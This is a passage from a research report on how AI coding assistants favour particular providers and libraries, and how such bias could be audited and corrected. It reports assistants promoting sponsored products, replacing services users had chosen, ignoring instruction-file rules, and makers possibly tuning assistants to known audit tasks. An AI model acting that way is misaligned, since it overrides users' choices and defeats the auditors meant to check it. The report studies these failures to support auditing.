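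Makers should disclose payments and ownership ties too, but a bare label probably isn't enough. A notice like "Northbase pays us, and we tell the assistant to suggest it first" is closer to the one that worked in the political experiment. If payment decides the recommendation, there is a good case for prohibiting the arrangement, as the Federal Trade Commission's headphone example suggests. In the book experiment, the share of people who bought sponsored books was 34 percentage points lower when the chatbot described all books neutrally than when it was told to promote the sponsored ones, while labels lowered that share by about 6 points.

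Listing alternatives is promising but easy to do badly. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A short instruction from the user, which the title describes as asking for a table, removed the preference for the sponsored option in all twelve. It did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. A developer could put a similar instruction in a project instruction file. But in Catal and colleagues' tests, where nobody had told the models to favour a sponsor, a list of alternatives did not reliably reduce bias.

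The descriptions in such a list can also influence what people choose. In the book experiment, people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added warnings about the other books or described them only briefly. A useful list would therefore give the same facts about every option, such as its price, its licence and how to export the data, and would take them from the providers' current documentation instead of the model's memory.

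The evidence is weakest for having the model explain why it recommended a provider. Where no payment or ownership tie lies behind a preference, the most useful disclosure a maker could make is how often its assistant picks each provider compared with assistants from unrelated companies, though someone would have to measure that first.

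## How could default recommendations be audited and corrected?

An audit is a repeatable test that measures how often an assistant picks each provider and compares those picks with a stated baseline. Existing studies contain most of the parts of a good audit, but none combines them all.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor first selects tasks that the assistant could reasonably complete in more than one way. Catal and colleagues used official documentation to confirm that several providers offered a comparable service for each task in VIBench, which tests whether models favour their makers. In *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, Lulla and Zhang (2026) set a similar condition for libraries in an experiment they planned in June. One of their tasks requires a web server to read incoming requests, and an agent can do this by importing a library such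 as h11 or by writing the code itself.

The auditor then removes tool names and any hints of them from the requests. In Lulla and Zhang's plan, researchers who didn't write a task description check it for hints, and the team keeps revising it until the reviewers find none in two rounds in a row.

Auditors run each request several times, each time from a fresh copy of the project, because leftover files can reveal an earlier answer. Amplifying had to collect its Python answers for the Fable test again after a contamination problem in June. Repeats show how much the picks vary, but they don't replace new requests. Catal and colleagues grouped the answers to each prompt when calculating their margins of error, so that five repeats didn't count as five independent pieces of evidence.

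An auditor must set rules in advance for identifying the assistant's picks, such as whether to record PostgreSQL or the company that hosts it. Catal and colleagues wrote a program that looks for code specific to each provider. Two of them labelled 400 samples by hand and agreed on 93%. After they revised the program, it matched the final labels 99.5% of the time. That figure overstates the program's accuracy, because they had used the same 400 samples to revise it.

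The auditor compares the results with a baseline and repeats the test after each update to the model or the agent software. Claude Code's most frequent pick changed in six of 19 categories between Amplifying's two tests, so an audit can go out of date within months.

### One set of picks, four verdicts

Suppose the maker of an assistant owns Northbase, one of four fictional database hosts. An auditor writes 20 requests that need a host and runs each one five times. In the 100 runs, the assistant picks Northbase 60 times, Southbase 20 times, Eastbase 15 times and Westbase 5 times.

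The top-choice share is 60%. The Herfindahl index also takes the other hosts into account. If sᵢ is the share of host i, then

H = Σ sᵢ² = 0.60² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.425

The Herfindahl index is 1 when one host gets every pick and 0.25 when four hosts get equal shares. An index of 0.425 means the picks are as concentrated as if the assistant had divided them evenly among about 2.4 hosts (1 / 0.425). Unlike the Gini index, the Herfindahl index doesn't change when the auditor adds a host that nobody picks.

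Neither number shows whether 60% is too much. That depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Northbase | Southbase | Eastbase | Westbase | Herfindahl index | Assistant's excess for Northbase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.250 | +35 points |
| Market share | 55% | 25% | 15% | 5% | 0.390 | +5 points |
| Experts' first choices | 30% | 45% | 15% | 10% | 0.325 | +30 points |
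| Unaffiliated models | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 0.525 | −10 points |

The assistant picks its maker's product, Northbase, much more often than the experts do, and much more often than it would if it chose every product equally. Its rate is close to Northbase's market share and lower than the rate among unaffiliated models.

The two smaller gaps could also be chance. If all 100 picks were independent, the margin of error on the 60% would be about 10 points either way. If the assistant always gave the same answer to a repeated request, the audit would contain only 20 independent picks, and the margin would be about 21 points. Uncertainty in the baseline would add to that.

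Equal shares are a sensible baseline only when the options are interchangeable. Blankenstein and colleagues tried to ensure this by grouping similar services. Lulla and Zhang reject the baseline because candidate libraries are rarely equally suitable. They plan to call a preference systematic if the leading library gets more than half of the picks and is the same for both agents and both programming languages. The language condition will be hard to meet because Python and JavaScript projects mostly can't use the same library.

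Market share is easier to find, and Zhang and colleagues suggest matching models' preferences to it. But that would make it harder for a better newcomer to gain users. The benchmark would also become circular if assistants' picks started to determine market share.

Expert rankings come closest to showing whether a recommendation suits the project, which is what a user wants to know. They are expensive, and experts can disagree or have commercial ties of their own. Comparing code with reference solutions is a cheaper approximation, which Twist and colleagues used to expose the unnecessary use of NumPy.

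Unaffiliated models are the best baseline for detecting whether a model favours its maker, but the comparison would miss a habit that all models shared, such as overusing Northbase. An auditor should therefore choose the baseline to fit the question, and publish that choice before collecting any picks.

### Who could run it?

An assistant's maker has the best access for an audit because it can test unreleased models, read the hidden instructions and, if its privacy rules allow, see which choices real users leave open. It also has the most to lose from a bad result, so outsiders need to check its figures.

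Academics can test released products with ordinary paid accounts. Zhang and colleagues' study used more than $5,000 worth of computing, and Lulla and Zhang expect their sessions to take about a month on two computers. But outside researchers usually can't tell why an assistant's choice changed, and a model's maker may withdraw it before anyone repeats the test.

A regulator could demand the maker's contracts, the results of its internal experiments and the instructions it gives the model. These records could show whether a recommendation was paid for or learned in training. The regulator would need legal power to obtain them, and it is unclear how much access current laws provide.

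Package registries could check whether assistants' library choices lead to installations. Agents would have to identify themselves when they download a library, and the registry would have to filter out repeat installations. The data still wouldn't cover hosting services or custom code. GitHub, which owns npm, also sells Copilot, so it isn't a neutral auditor.

### Tuning to a known test

A maker that knows the audit's tasks could train its assistant to spread its picks evenly on those tasks and change nothing elsewhere. A vendor could also tune its product's materials, for example by using Amplifying's service to rerun a task after each change, and could end up with documentation that works mainly for the wording of one test. The models that Blankenstein and colleagues tested favoured services whose descriptions resembled the request, so a vendor that knew the request could copy its words.

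Auditors can make it harder for makers to tune their assistants to the test by keeping some tasks secret. If Northbase's excess fell from 30 points to 5 on the public tasks but stayed at 30 on the secret ones, the maker probably tuned to the test. But outsiders can't check secret tasks for errors or bias. Lulla and Zhang plan to release their whole benchmark, which would let others repeat the study but also let makers prepare for it. One compromise is to publish each set of tasks after retiring it.

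### What correction prompts have achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested whether users could correct provider bias by adding a sentence or two to the request. They tested the seven models from their main study on 20 requests for new programs and 200 requests about existing code.

For new programs, asking the model to answer fairly and objectively barely changed how concentrated its choices were. The average Gini index was 0.86 without the request and 0.87 with it. Asking for five versions of the code, each with a different service, lowered the index by about 0.10, but the model had to write five programs instead of one. Part of the reduction is automatic, because five versions with different services must spread the picks. If users always keep the first version, their software may be no more varied than before.

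Specific instructions worked better for existing code. The table shows how often, on average, the seven models replaced the service the user had chosen.

| Addition to the request | Answers that replaced the user's service |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Answer fairly and objectively | 44% |
| Don't change the service | 20% |
| Use this named service | 10% |

The increase to 44% may have little to do with fairness, since a prompt asking for a quick answer had the same effect. Most users would also see a smaller improvement than the 20 points gained by naming the service, because the researchers deliberately included many requests that had already triggered replacements. In their full set, the replacement rate was only 2%. Naming the service eliminated about two thirds of replacements in this difficult sample, which is a more useful figure than the 20 points.

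A vague request also did little good in a test of AI recommendation systems outside coding. *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (2026) found that adding the word "diversity" to the prompt did not reduce the models' bias towards popular items and made their recommendations less accurate. Giving the models explicit information about each item's rank worked better.

### Do project instruction files work?

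A project instruction file can name the approved service once, so that users don't have to repeat it in every request. Lulla and Zhang's protocol is the most direct plan for testing whether such files change an agent's choices. It gives Claude Code and Codex five projects, each with five stages, in both Python and JavaScript. The protocol contains nine hypotheses but no results. The main comparisons are:

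- no instructions, a preference for existing libraries, or a preference for custom code
- a mild preference for using a library, or a ban on writing the feature from scratch
- a list of approved libraries, or a list of prohibited ones
- permission to act freely, or a setting that lets the agent stop and ask
- an instruction to report every new library, or no such instruction

The researchers will score the reports on coverage, the share of newly used libraries that the agent names, and precision, the share of named libraries that are real and in use. If an agent adds five libraries but names only three of them, plus one it never used, its coverage is 60% and its precision is 75%.

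The approved and prohibited lists will both contain the five most downloaded libraries for each task. Agents often choose popular libraries anyway, so the approved list may change their choices little. Prohibiting those five is a harder test of whether the agent obeys. The plan also includes only one run per condition, unless repeated runs differ too often in a preliminary test.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that agents generally follow AGENTS.md files. Agents used the Python installer uv 1.6 times per task when the file named it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some projects whose files named uv probably relied on it already, so the files may not explain the whole difference. The files raised running costs by more than 20% on average and did not significantly improve the agents' success rate. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*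 (2026) also found no benefit for correctness in three Python projects, though it could have missed a gain of less than about 10 to 15 points. Neither result is a reason to avoid a file meant to control which tools an agent uses.

However, agents don't always follow instructions. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with a file that required a short comment at the start of every function. Sonnet 4.6 included the comment in 60% to 68% of functions, whether the file had 25 lines or 500. Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. An instruction that applies to every function is easier to forget than one that applies to a single choice of database, so these rates may not apply to choices of tools. Still, they suggest that a company shouldn't rely on a written rule alone where a mistake would be serious.

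### Comparing the remedies

An organisation can enforce its rules with software that inspects an agent's changes and blocks any that break them. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tests such a check for outdated libraries. When an agent tries to add an old version, the check blocks the change and supplies the latest version number. Without the check, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. With it, Claude ended on the latest version in 93% of the runs where it had first chosen an old one, and DeepSeek in 96%.

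The check failed in two runs because the program didn't recognise an unusual way of listing a library. DeepSeek sometimes treated the correction as a possible attack because the version number was newer than anything in its training data. Always requiring the latest version also creates a security risk, since that rule would probably have directed agents to the malicious release during the axios hijack.

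The same kind of check could enforce an **organisation-wide approved list**. Experts within the organisation would review each database or login service once, and teams would learn to maintain a few products well. But someone must keep the list current and handle exceptions, and a slow approval process could keep out better tools.

An approved list can also create a monoculture. Suppose a company follows the invented assistant's picks, which gives its hosting choices a Herfindahl index of 0.425. Approving only Northbase would raise the index to 1, and even an equal split between two approved hosts would raise it to 0.5. But if four companies of equal size each approved a different host, the index across all four would be 0.25. Approved lists are therefore most dangerous when many organisations copy the same one.

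**Random choice among equivalents** prevents this kind of concentration, but database hosts are rarely equivalent. An even split would send 25% of the example's projects to Westbase, which the experts ranked first for only 10% of requests. Choosing at random once per organisation would spare each company from maintaining four hosts, but could still leave it with a poor match.

A **required question** before a consequential choice lets the user add information the agent lacks, such as an existing contract or a legal limit on where data may be stored. But it interrupts the work, which matters most when nobody is there to answer. In McMillan's study, where the setup gave Opus 4.7 no way to receive a reply, the model responded to 38 of 150 tasks with a question and no code. It did this in 40% of tasks without an instruction file and 18% with one, so settling common choices in advance may reduce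 interruptions. A question also helps little if the user doesn't know the alternatives. In the search-engine experiment, almost everyone asked to choose kept Google.

**Secure templates** are best suited to settings that users are unlikely to know about. A template is a starting project that already contains protections, such as limits on login attempts and rules about who may read each table, so the agent only has to preserve them. Ong and Vikati's security tests indirectly support this approach, since both agents did better with FastAPI, which supplies some of the security code, than with Next.js. Nobody has run the same test with and without a secure template.

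Somebody has to maintain the template, and its choice of framework and database becomes another default. A flaw in the template would also spread to every project that starts from it, and developers would have to fix each project separately because they can't update copied code by installing a new version.
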